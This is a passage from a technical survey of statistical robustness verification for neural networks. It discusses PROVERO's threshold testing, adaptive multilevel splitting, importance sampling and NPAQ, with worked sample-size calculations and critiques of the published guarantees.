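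*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the sampling at the time of use by training a second network to predict $p_A$ from the clean image, so that one run replaces 10,000. To correct the network's errors, it compares the predictions with sampled lower limits on a separate set of images, finds an offset large enough to cover the overestimate on most of them, and subtracts that offset from every later prediction. On four datasets, the share of images certified stays within 0.84 percentage points of the share certified by ordinary sampling. The later savings outweigh the initial sampling and training only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or around 200,000 when the alternative is an adaptive sampling method.

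Park and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than the one it replaces. Cohen and colleagues' failure probability of 0.001 holds for each image separately, over the random noise. Park and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so failures may be concentrated on one kind of image, and the guarantee no longer holds if the source changes. Their main experiments also allow a total failure probability of 0.25, both for their own method and for the sampling methods. At that setting, up to a quarter of the radii could rest on an overestimate of $p_A$.

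Lin and colleagues replace the network near $x$ with a linear approximation, use it to derive an approximate distribution of class probabilities, and draw the 100,000 samples from that distribution. Compared with running the network on the samples, this reduces the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. But the Clopper–Pearson limit then covers only the error of sampling from the approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the network, which more samples cannot reduce.

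The paper's own results suggest that the difference is large. For networks trained without noise, at $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the method gives 85.4% as the share of images correctly classified with $p_A$ above one half, while direct sampling gives 8.4%. If both figures describe the same network, the supposed lower limit is above the true $p_A$ for roughly three images in four, and the radii provide little information about the smoothed classifier. In the same comparison, Voráček's betting method took 1.2 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 on ImageNet. It is slower than the approximation, but it samples the network itself, so the original guarantee still holds.

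## PROVERO: deciding whether the rate is below a threshold

An analyst often needs to know only whether a violation rate is below a threshold. Checking this takes far fewer samples than estimating the rate precisely, unless the rate is close to the threshold. PROVERO, which Baluta and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in May 2021, performs this check. It only draws perturbed inputs and runs the network on them, so it needs no access to the weights and also works on networks with internal randomness.

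### The guarantee and the gap

The user chooses a threshold $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and a failure probability $\delta$. If $p$ is the true violation rate, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{Yes}] \ge 1-\delta \ \text{ if } p \le \theta, \qquad \Pr[\text{No}] \ge 1-\delta \ \text{ if } p > \theta + \eta.$$

If $p$ lies between $\theta$ and $\theta+\eta$, either answer is allowed. Without this gap, no fixed number of samples would be enough, because $p$ could be arbitrarily close to the threshold. An exact method must answer correctly even within the gap, and *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding exactly whether the rate is below a threshold is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that can be stated as deciding whether more than half of all possible certificates are valid, and it contains all of NP.

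A Yes supports only the claim that the rate is at most $\theta+\eta$. This matters when $\eta$ is large compared with $\theta$. One of the settings in the PROVERO paper is $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$, so a Yes guarantees only a rate below 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold. (The algorithm is stricter than its guarantee here. Its last test takes about 29,600 samples and returns Yes for at most ten changed outputs, and by the binomial distribution this would happen less than 1% of the time if the rate were 0.0007 or more.)

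### TESTER: one test of two rates

The basic routine, TESTER, takes two rates $\theta_1 < \theta_2$ and decides whether $p$ is at most $\theta_1$ or above $\theta_2$. It draws $N$ samples and compares the observed share of changed outputs, $\hat p$, with a cut-off $t$ between the two rates. It returns Yes if $\hat p \le t$ and No otherwise.

Let $\eta_1 = t - \theta_1$ and $\eta_2 = \theta_2 - t$. If the true rate is $\theta_1$, a wrong No requires $\hat p$ to be too high by $\eta_1$. If it is $\theta_2$, a wrong Yes requires $\hat p$ to be too low by $\eta_2$. The multiplicative Chernoff bound keeps both probabilities below $\delta$ when

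$$N \ge \frac{3\theta_1}{\eta_1^2}\ln\frac1\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad N \ge \frac{2\theta_2}{\eta_2^2}\ln\frac1\delta.$$

Raising $t$ relaxes the first requirement and tightens the second, so the best cut-off is the one that makes them equal. With $a = \sqrt{3\theta_1}$ and $b = \sqrt{2\theta_2}$, this gives

$$N = \left(\frac{a+b}{\theta_2-\theta_1}\right)^{2}\ln\frac1\delta, \qquad t = \frac{b\,\theta_1 + a\,\theta_2}{a+b}.$$

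The number of samples TESTER needs depends mainly on how far apart the two rates are. With 99% confidence, it needs 69 samples to distinguish 0.1 from 0.5, but about 4.6 million to distinguish 0.1 from 0.101.

### BINPCERTIFY: from wide intervals to narrow ones

The full algorithm, BINPCERTIFY, tries the cheap tests first. It alternates between two kinds of interval:

- A proving interval has its right end at $\theta$ and is at first $(0, \theta)$. If TESTER returns Yes on it, the run ends with Yes.
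- A refuting interval has its left end at $\theta+\eta$ and is at first $(\theta+\eta, 1)$. If TESTER returns No on it, the run ends with No.

The algorithm ignores a No on a proving interval and a Yes on a refuting one. If neither test ends the run, the algorithm halves both intervals by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, then tests again with fresh samples. Once both intervals have width $\eta$, it runs TESTER on $(\theta, \theta+\eta)$ and returns the result.

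Each test can go wrong, so the algorithm divides $\delta$ equally among the largest number of tests it could need,

$$n = 3 + \max\!\left(0, \log_2\frac{\theta}{\eta}\right) + \max\!\left(0, \log_2\frac{1-\theta-\eta}{\eta}\right).$$

If $p \le \theta$, only a refuting test or the final test can wrongly return No. Since $p is no higher than the left end of any of these tests' intervals, each should return No with probability at most $\delta/n$. If $p > \theta+\eta$, the same argument bounds the probability of a wrong Yes from each proving test and the final test. By the union bound, the total failure probability is at most $\delta$.

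### A worked example

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the saving with $\theta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a true rate of 0.3. Here $n$ is about 19.5, so each test has a failure probability of about 0.0005. The first six tests are as follows.

| Interval | Samples | The run ends if | Chance of this at $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| proving, (0, 0.1) | 152 | no output changes | practically 0 |
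| refuting, (0.101, 1) | 37 | at least 14 change | 19% |
| proving, (0.05, 0.1) | 2,110 | at most 154 change | practically 0 |
| refuting, (0.101, 0.5505) | 96 | at least 25 change | 83% |
| proving, (0.075, 0.1) | 10,291 | at most 904 change | practically 0 |
| refuting, (0.101, 0.3258) | 277 | at least 54 change | over 99.9% |

About a fifth of runs therefore end after 189 samples, two thirds after 2,395, and nearly all the rest after 12,963. The average is about 3,400. Baluta and colleagues give 4,246 for this example, which their printed formulas do not reproduce. Either figure is far below the 55 million samples they calculate for direct estimation. If the true rate were close to 0.1, the algorithm would have to run every test and use about 15 million samples.

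Most of the 2,395 samples in a typical run are wasted. Of the first 152 samples, about 46 change the output, which would happen less than once in a billion runs if the rate were 0.1. But a proving test can only end the run with a Yes, so the algorithm discards this evidence and later uses 2,110 samples for another proving test. The betting method from the previous section, which keeps all its data, would typically reach a No after about 50 samples.

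A Yes can also come quickly. The tool's documentation, by Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2021), shows a run with $\theta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$ on a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The first test draws 144 samples, finds no changed output and returns Yes in about half a second. By the zero-change rule, 68 samples with no changed output would have been enough for that test.

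### Where the savings in the experiments come from

Baluta and colleagues evaluated PROVERO on 38 ordinary image classifiers. Thirty-three were MNIST networks with up to about 90,000 hidden units, and five were ImageNet networks with about 15 to 50 million. For each network, they took 100 images and kept those it classified correctly. They tried eleven $L_\infty$ radii from 0.01 to 0.25 on MNIST and four $L_2$ radii from 2/255 to 14/255 on ImageNet.

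The algorithm finished within 10 minutes per MNIST image and 33 minutes per ImageNet image. It returned neither Yes nor No in fewer than 5% of the MNIST cases and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases. (As printed, TESTER has a single cut-off and always returns one or the other, so the undecided cases presumably come from some detail of the implementation.)

These results show that PROVERO runs on large networks, but the ImageNet perturbations are very small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a random point in the largest ball differs from the original image by about 0.00014 per value. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 28 times larger, so such noise is unlikely to change many predictions.

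Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needs 27 times fewer samples than direct estimation on MNIST with $\theta = \eta = 0.01$, and 687 times fewer with $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$. Halving the intervals explains little of this reduction. In all their settings $\theta$ is no larger than $\eta$, so even the first proving interval is too narrow for the algorithm to test. The algorithm can then return Yes only after running every refuting test and the final test. In the second setting, such a full run takes 83,121 samples, which is the median count they report.

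A single call to TESTER on $(\theta, \theta+\eta)$ would be cheaper for these robust images. The table compares the costs for $\delta = 0.01$.

| $\theta$ and $\eta$ | Full PROVERO run | One call to TESTER | Direct estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 20,753 | 6,400 | 553,000 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 177,000 | 64,000 | 55 million |
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | 83,121 | 19,000 | 55 million |

So most of the reported saving comes from TESTER's sample-size formula, which takes advantage of the small threshold. An exact binomial test would need only about 10,600 samples in the last row. Halving does help when the rate is far above the threshold, as in the worked example, where a single call to TESTER would need 4.6 million samples.

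The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. For $\theta = \eta = 0.001$, Baluta and colleagues report averages of about 645,000 to 664,000 samples on three of the networks, nearly four times as many as a full run uses. These averages would make sense if they were totals over the four radii tested on each image.

### Checking the guarantee at small thresholds

The proof that TESTER is reliable uses the Chernoff upper-tail bound, $\Pr[\hat p \ge \mu + \eta] \le e^{-N\eta^2/(3\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the true rate. The paper states this bound for every $\eta$ between 0 and 1, but the early refuting tests use it with $\eta$ many times larger than $\mu$, where it does not hold.

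With $\theta = \eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the first refuting interval is (0.002, 1). TESTER takes 17 samples and sets the cut-off at about 0.054, which is 27 times the interval's left end. Since 17 × 0.054 is less than one, a single changed output makes the test return No. If the true rate is 0.001, the correct answer is Yes, and the proof bounds the probability of a wrong No from this test at about 1 in 1,300. The actual probability is $1 - 0.999^{17}$, or 1.7%. The later refuting tests bring the total to about 2%, twice the guaranteed maximum of 1%.

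The excess disappears when the true rate is below about 0.0005. The overall guarantee holds in the other two settings. With $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the first two refuting tests exceed their individual limits, but at $p = \theta$ the total chance of a wrong No is only about 0.5%.

This flaw affects only the No answers. The probability of a wrong Yes depends on the lower tail, where the Chernoff bound is valid in every case that TESTER uses. A Yes is therefore at least as reliable as stated in the paper. Choosing the cut-offs from the binomial distribution instead would fix the problem without changing the rest of the algorithm.

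### Adversarial hardness

Baluta and colleagues use PROVERO to define adversarial hardness, a measure of robustness that does not depend on any particular attack. An image's adversarial hardness is the largest perturbation radius at which PROVERO returns Yes, with $\theta = \eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$. They find it by running the algorithm at different radii.

The 99% confidence applies to each run separately, so in a search of ten runs the failure probability can reach 10% under the union bound, before counting the excess wrong Noes. A search by repeated halving also assumes that the adversarial density rises with the radius. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption for their radius search and note that it usually holds, although nobody has proved it.

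Baluta and colleagues compared adversarial hardness with the smallest perturbations found by two attacks that use the network's gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping it inside an $L_\infty$ ball. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a misclassified input at a small $L_2$ distance. On 25 images per network, the Pearson correlation between hardness and the smallest perturbation averaged 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W.

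The correlations vary considerably around these averages. On the five ImageNet networks the means are only 0.72 and 0.65, and Inception-v3 has 0.58 and 0.49. The lowest correlation is 0.39, for C&W on a large MNIST network trained with the DiffAI defence. The paper describes every correlation as significant at the 1% level, but with 25 images a correlation of 0.39 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.06.

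Baluta and colleagues suggest using adversarial hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. Their correlations show that, within one network, images that are hard to attack also tend to have a large hardness, but this does not establish that a network with a larger average hardness better resists attack. A direct test would rank the 38 networks by average hardness and by resistance to attack, then compare the rankings. The paper does not include such a test.

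### The comparisons with ERAN and PixelDP

ERAN is a conventional verifier. It works layer by layer, computing a region that is certain to contain every possible value of each unit. If the region at the output contains only the original class, the proof succeeds. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the region may include outputs that no perturbed input produces.

Baluta and colleagues ran ERAN's fastest usable analysis on the 33 MNIST networks. At radii above 0.05, the analysis was inconclusive for more than half of the images. PROVERO finished in all of these cases and returned Yes or No in over 95%. On the five ImageNet networks, ERAN timed out.

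The two tools check different properties, so this is not evidence that PROVERO is the better verifier. A Yes from ERAN means that the set contains no adversarial inputs, while a Yes from PROVERO at $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.001$ allows up to 0.11% of the inputs to be adversarial. Baluta and colleagues therefore call PROVERO complementary. They also report, as a sanity check, that PROVERO returned Yes whenever ERAN did. This checks only the software, because if no input in the set changes the output, a sample cannot contain one that does.

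The last experiment used PixelDP, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, averages the results and certifies an $L_2$ radius within which no perturbation changes the prediction. Baluta and colleagues tested PixelDP on 25 CIFAR-10 images, at its certified radius and at larger radii, with $\theta = \eta = 0.01$. PROVERO still returned Yes at five times the certified radius. Each test took 20,753 samples and about 25 minutes.

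They conclude that fewer than 1% of the perturbations at this distance are adversarial, but with $\eta = 0.01$ the test only guarantees that the share is at most 2%. The result shows that random perturbations remain mostly harmless at five times the radius of PixelDP's worst-case certificate. It does not extend the certificate to that distance, because the certificate rules out every adversarial input within its radius.

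### What later tests found

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) report the most detailed later test of PROVERO in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*. They searched for the largest radius that PROVERO accepts on twelve MNIST networks, allowing an error rate of 1%, and compared it with ERAN's lower limit and PGD's upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial input.

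In most cases PROVERO accepted a radius of more than 100 on the 255-step brightness scale, beyond the distance at which PGD had found an adversarial input. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the share of images that PROVERO accepted was above the upper limit from PGD, and this share hardly changed as the radius grew from 2 to 8. The correlations in the original paper are compatible with these results, because two measures can rise and fall together while differing greatly in size.

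The large radii are consistent with PROVERO's guarantee, which allows about 1% of the inputs to be adversarial. Li and colleagues treat the radii as a lack of precision, which is fair if the aim is to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial input. The use of adversarial hardness as a stand-in for attack distances does suggest that aim. The section "When sampling gives misleading answers" explains why adversarial inputs can be so rare and still so close.

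Their own tool, DeepPAC, gets more out of each sample by recording the network's scores as well as the predicted class:

1. It samples perturbed inputs and records how far the score of each other class lies below that of the correct class.
2. It fits a linear function to each of these differences and finds a margin $\lambda$ such that, with high confidence, the functions are accurate to within $\lambda$ on all but 1% of the perturbation set.
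3. It computes the worst value that any of the linear functions reaches in the ball, which is easy because the maximum lies at a corner, and adds $\lambda$. If the correct class still wins, DeepPAC accepts the radius.

DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the limits from ERAN and PGD. Its formal guarantee still permits adversarial inputs in the 1% that the margin does not cover, so the better agreement is an experimental finding. That agreement depends on the network being close to linear within the ball. The fitted function also indicates where to look for a failure, and Li and colleagues used it to find a slightly altered picture of a dandelion that a commercial image-recognition service labelled "sky".

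They also compared the radii with a separate measure of a network's confidence in its prediction. On the two convolutional MNIST networks trained without a defence, PROVERO's radii correlated more strongly with this measure than DeepPAC's did. On the four trained with a defence, the correlation strength was 0.39 to 0.52 for PROVERO and 0.65 to 0.74 for DeepPAC. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the weak C&W correlations that Baluta and colleagues found on some defended networks.

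Huang and colleagues address the same threshold question with one fixed-size test. On a small CIFAR-10 network, 70% of images passed at a threshold of 0.001 and an $L_\infty$ radius of 18.49/255, although earlier work indicates that attacks succeed on almost all images at 8/255. The test took 3.3 seconds on an 18-layer network, compared with nearly 50 minutes for ERAN.

The stated error probability of 0.1% is wrong, however, because the formulas use the variance $p(1-p)$ instead of its square root. For a threshold of 0.001, the test draws 8,991 samples and passes an image if at most eight change the output. An image with a rate of exactly 0.001 would pass about 46% of the time. A pass still shows, with 99.9% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.0024, so the contrast with the attack results holds.

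Researchers have continued to study the question under the name "probabilistic robustness", the subject of the guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025). Later tools have mostly replaced PROVERO's algorithm. *PRoA*, for example, uses the adaptive bound mentioned earlier and can return a third answer, that it cannot verify the property. *BaB-prob* (2025) compares several verifiers that bound probabilities from a network's weights and does not include PROVERO. The published PROVERO code has only the robustness property built in, but a user can add another by writing a routine that draws a sample and checks it.

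## Multilevel splitting: sampling for rare output changes

Plain sampling needs hundreds of billions of draws to measure a violation rate of one in a billion accurately. Multilevel splitting needs far fewer, because it moves samples towards a violation in stages. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described the idea in 1951 for particle physics. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied a later version, adaptive multilevel splitting, to neural networks. Statisticians also call this version subset simulation (*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, 2014).

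### A small probability as a product of larger ones

The method needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an input is to a violation. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues use the logit margin. Logits are the numbers that a classifier computes for each class before it picks the largest. If $z_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$, and $c$ is the class of the original input, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c}\,\bigl(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\bigr),$$

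and the output changes when $s(x) \ge 0$ (ties aside). Now choose levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$. An input whose score reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the violation rate is

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\bigl[s(X) \ge L_k \mid s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\bigr].$$

In the unit square with the threshold at 1.98, the rate is 0.0002 and the score is $x_1 + x_2 - 1.98$. A tenth of the square has a score above −0.427. A tenth of that part scores above −0.121, and a tenth of what remains scores above −0.025. A fifth of that region lies in the triangle where the output changes. Multiplying these fractions gives the rate, $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$. A thousand points are enough for a reasonable estimate of each fraction.

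### The algorithm

The right levels are unknown at the start, so the adaptive version sets them as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that only the top tenth of the inputs reach, or at zero if that score is positive. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of inputs at or above the level.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, then draw $N$ copies at random from the survivors.
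4. Move each copy by $M$ Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step proposes a random nearby point. Under a uniform input distribution, the copy moves there if the point is in the perturbation set and its score is still above the level. Otherwise it stays put.
5. Stop if the level is zero. If not, go back to step 2 with the moved inputs.

Without step 4, the sample would soon consist of duplicates of a few inputs. Given enough steps, the copies spread over the whole region above the level and behave like a fresh sample from it. The program also tunes the step size. It halves a copy's step size after a round in which fewer than 23.4% of the proposed moves succeeded, and otherwise raises it by 2%. (Text has no such small steps, so for language models researchers apply splitting to the activations instead, as "Estimating rare outputs of language models" describes.)

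If a tenth of the inputs survive each level, a rate of one in a billion takes about nine levels. With Webb and colleagues' usual settings of $N = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1000$, nine levels take about 90 million runs of the network. Each level leaves 1,000 survivors, which gives a relative error of about 3%, and nine independent errors of this size combine to about 9%. Plain sampling would need roughly 120 billion draws for the same accuracy. The advantage grows for rarer changes, because a rate a thousand times smaller takes only three more levels.

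### The cut-off that returns zero

If no input violates the property, the score never reaches zero, and the algorithm as described would run forever, with levels rising towards the highest score in the set. Webb and colleagues therefore add a cut-off, $P_{\min}$. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below $P_{\min}$ the algorithm stops and returns zero.

In one experiment the cut-off was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Many violations could remain even below this cut-off. An $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image contains at least $10^{1109}$ different images at 8-bit precision, so a share of $10^{-109}$ could still be $10^{1000}$ images.

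### What Webb and colleagues found

The main test used 500 properties of a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already established that 172 of the properties can be violated and 328 cannot. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found no violation for 8 of the 172, which puts their violation rates below about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Splitting found violations of all 172. It returned zero for the other 328, as any sampling method would.

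The other experiments measured how often uniform noise changes an image's class.

| Test | Network | Plain sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 6 inputs, under 100 units | 10 billion draws, 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion draws, 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, about 2 million weights | 5 million draws, about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

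The two methods agreed closely wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure. On CIFAR-100, Webb and colleagues used only 300 inputs per level because the graphics card's memory was limited. At a violation rate of one in a billion, the relative error would be about 50% even under ideal conditions, which is still small on a logarithmic plot covering many powers of ten.

The number of Markov chain steps, $M$, mattered more on images than on the collision network. On MNIST, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many input values, needed more steps, as did rarer violations. On the collision network, $M$ made little difference when a tenth of the inputs survived each level, but it mattered when a quarter or a half did. This is probably because keeping more inputs requires more levels (about 30 for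 a rate of one in a billion when half survive), which gives errors from incomplete mixing more chances to build up.

For rates too small for plain sampling, Webb and colleagues could compare their image estimates only with their own estimates at the largest $M$. Agreement between these estimates shows that increasing $M$ no longer changes the result much, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent method.

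They also followed an MNIST network through 100 rounds of training with a provable defence by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, against perturbations of radius up to 0.1. The violation rate at radius 0.2 fell, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds. The defence's own certificates could not be computed at radius 0.2 or 0.3 because the graphics card ran out of memory.

### How far to trust the estimate

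A positive estimate always comes with inputs that violate the property, which anyone can check by running the network. A zero is much weaker evidence, because it can mean that there are no violations, that their rate is below the cut-off, or that the sampling failed to reach them. Webb and colleagues' zeros lack the stated error probability that PROVERO's answers have for any network.

The estimate is unbiased if the samples at every level are perfect and the score has a continuous distribution. This is the main theoretical result, which Webb and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset. Real Markov chains run for a finite number of steps from related starting points, so the samples are never quite perfect. An unbiased estimate can also be badly wrong in nearly every run.

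Suppose the threshold on the unit square is 1.9998, so the triangle has an area of $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Suppose the output also changes inside a small square of side 0.002 centred at (0.2, 0.2), which affects the score only at points inside it. The true rate is then about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, almost all of it from the small square. With 1,000 inputs, the first sample misses the small square 99.6% of the time. The first level then removes the inputs near it, and unless a long jump lands inside, the run ends in the triangle with an estimate near $2 \times 10^{-8}$, about 200 times too low.

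The probability that all 30 runs miss the square in their first samples is 89%. Their estimates would then agree closely, so the error bars would be narrow despite the miss. The average over many runs would still be right, because about one run in 250 starts with a point in the square and returns roughly 0.001. The barely visible error bars in Webb and colleagues' figures, which come from 30 runs, therefore can't rule out a failure region that every run missed.

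*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) justifies the usual confidence intervals for splitting by proving that the estimate is approximately normal for large samples, but the proof also assumes ideal sampling at each level. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) points out that Webb and colleagues provide no formal bound, and derives one that holds with high probability for any architecture and input distribution. That bound uses ordinary random samples, so it can't show that a rate is far below one divided by the sample size.

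### Splitting as a test with an error rate

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned splitting into a test of whether the rate is below a critical value $p_c$. At each iteration, their version removes only the lowest-scoring input and replaces it with a copy of a surviving input. It then moves the copy by $t$ steps while keeping its score above that of the removed input. The program stops when all $N$ inputs are violations or it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

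With ideal sampling, the number of replacements before all the inputs are violations follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$. For $N = 2$ and a rate of $10^{-10}$, the mean is 46. If the inputs are not all violations after 64 iterations, the test reports that the rate is below $10^{-10}$, with at most a 1% chance of error. For $10^{-30}$, the limit is 167 iterations. The number of network runs grows with $\log(1/p_c)$, whereas PROVERO's grows with $1/p_c$. At 40 steps per replacement, the test for $10^{-10}$ takes about 2,600 runs. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a violation to support the same conclusion.

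Two inputs are enough for a test, but the estimate they give is usually far too low. Each replacement halves the estimated rate, and at a true rate of one in a billion a typical run makes 41 replacements. The resulting estimate is $2^{-41}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which is some two thousand times too low. A few runs give much higher estimates, which bring the average back to the true rate. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error shrinks to about 5%.

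The 1% error bound also holds only in the limit of many steps per replacement, and results on ACAS Xu suggest that 40 steps are sometimes too few. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft. Tit and colleagues tested five properties on each network with $p_c = 10^{-50}$ and compared the results with those of the ERAN verifier in a complete mode. The test passed all 107 cases that ERAN proved safe, but also 9 of the 112 that ERAN found unsafe. It made the same decisions in all ten repeated runs.

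Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to $p_c$ not being low enough, but it is more plausible that the samples got stuck at high-scoring inputs, the same way in every run, and never reached the violations. Their explanation seems unlikely because the networks have only five inputs, so a box containing $10^{-50}$ of the input space must have at least one side no longer than a ten-billionth of that input's range.

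On MNIST at radius 0.1, with $p_c = 10^{-35}$, the test passed 85% of images, while ERAN's fast analysis proved 22% safe. The test never fails an image that has no violations, so the true share of images without violations lies between 22% and 85%. On ImageNet, with $p_c = 10^{-15}$ and 20 steps per replacement, the test passed 81% of images for the classifier ResNet50 at radius 0.02, after an average of about 1,500 network runs per image. That is very few runs for a claim about a probability of one in a quadrillion, but the claim is reliable only if 20 steps are enough.

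### Moving the samples with gradients

Later work by the same group gives reason for doubt. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, replaced the random steps with steps that use the gradient of the score, which is cheap to compute for a neural network. Gradient-based moves need a smooth distribution, so the method replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty. At stage $k$ it samples from

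$$\pi_k(x) \propto e^{-\beta_k V(x)}\,\pi_0(x), \qquad V(x) = \max(-s(x),\, 0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the input distribution. Violations have $V = 0$ and incur no penalty. At $\beta = 0$ the samples come from the ordinary input distribution, and as $\beta$ grows they concentrate on violations. The estimated rate is again a product with one factor per stage.

On a linear model with a known rate of $10^{-6}$, the gradient methods did somewhat better than the others, and the gap disappeared as the number of network runs grew. At $10^{-12}$ they were clearly better, even with each gradient counted as two runs. On an MNIST network at radius 0.15, Webb and colleagues' method gave estimates far too low with few steps and needed at least 500 steps per level to reach the reference value. The gradient method needed 10, and its results varied less from run to run. (The reference value came from a much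 longer run of the gradient method itself, but the other methods converged to it too.)

Tit and colleagues report that on ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, Webb and colleagues' method returned a rate of zero even with large numbers of samples and steps, while the gradient methods found violations. The false zero is therefore a practical problem on large networks, but the comparison covers only one image for ResNet18, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

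### Importance sampling from the likeliest failures

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution that makes violations more common, then weights them to correct for the change. If $f$ is the original density and $g$ the new one, each violation $x$ counts as $f(x)/g(x)$ instead of 1. Suppose the noise is a single standard normal variable and the output changes when it is above 4 or below −8. The violation rate is about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. With draws from a normal distribution centred at 4, about half are violations, and a few thousand draws give a good estimate.

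With a neural network, it is hard to find where to centre the new distribution. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) solved this with optimization in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, for Gaussian noise and piecewise linear models such as ReLU networks. Their program first finds the most probable violation by solving a mixed-integer problem, in which whole-number variables represent the on/off states of the ReLU units. It then draws a plane through that point, removes everything beyond the plane from the search, and looks for the most probable violation in what is left, repeating these steps until no violations remain. The new distribution is an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians centred on all these "dominating points".

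This method can't overlook a failure region the way splitting can, because the last search proves that none is left. Bai and colleagues also prove that as the violation becomes rarer, the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially in the threshold that defines the violation, whereas with plain sampling it grows exponentially.

The drawback is the number of searches required. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, trained to classify telescope images, had 217 dominating points. With all of them, 50,000 samples gave tight confidence intervals. In the published version, Bai and colleagues report that finding the first point took less than half a second on networks with 150 to 200 hidden units but only two inputs. On an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 40 hidden units, the group's program took a week to find the first 100 points, and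 they stopped it before it had finished.

Bai, Huang and colleagues argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) that a complete list is often unnecessary. In the one-dimensional example, a draw below −8 would have a weight of at least $2 \times 10^{17}$, which makes the theoretical variance enormous. But such a draw has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-33}$, and the region contributes almost nothing to the true rate, so leaving it out is harmless. On the MNIST network, estimates using between 1 and 41 points were nearly identical, and they matched plain sampling with ten million draws wherever plain sampling gave an answer.

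This works only if the omitted regions are minor, and it is hard to tell from the samples when they are not. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underestimation and recommend using the full list when it is feasible to compute. Arief, Cen and colleagues, who study autonomous vehicles, warn that rarity can lead to serious underestimates that are hard to detect.

Adversarial attacks can find the failure regions with less computation. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use these attacks to decide where to sample and report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They note that the method depends on the attack's success and can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet images. An attack also doesn't prove that it has found every important region.

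*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) combines importance sampling with abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation computes a region that contains every violation, and the algorithm uses this region to guide the sampling. The region may also include many harmless inputs, so the algorithm still has to estimate by sampling how much of it consists of violations.

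## NPAQ: turning a binarized network into a formula and counting solutions

Sampling and splitting only run the network and look at what comes out. NPAQ, which Baluta and colleagues presented in 2019, works from the network's weights instead. It translates the network and a property into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the inputs with that property, then estimates how many solutions there are, and hence the violation rate under a uniform distribution. (The name stands for Neural Property Approximate Quantifier.)

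The translation works for binarized networks, in which every weight is +1 or −1 and every hidden unit has only two possible outputs. These networks suit small devices because they use little memory and run fast. A count for a binarized network may not hold for the ordinary network it replaces, as "When a proven answer is wrong" explains.

### From units to clauses

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, rescales the sum with constants learned in training, and turns on if the result is at least zero. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs, each +1 or −1. Its first hidden unit turns on if

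$$0.8\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2.0 + 0.37) + 2.0 \ge 0,$$

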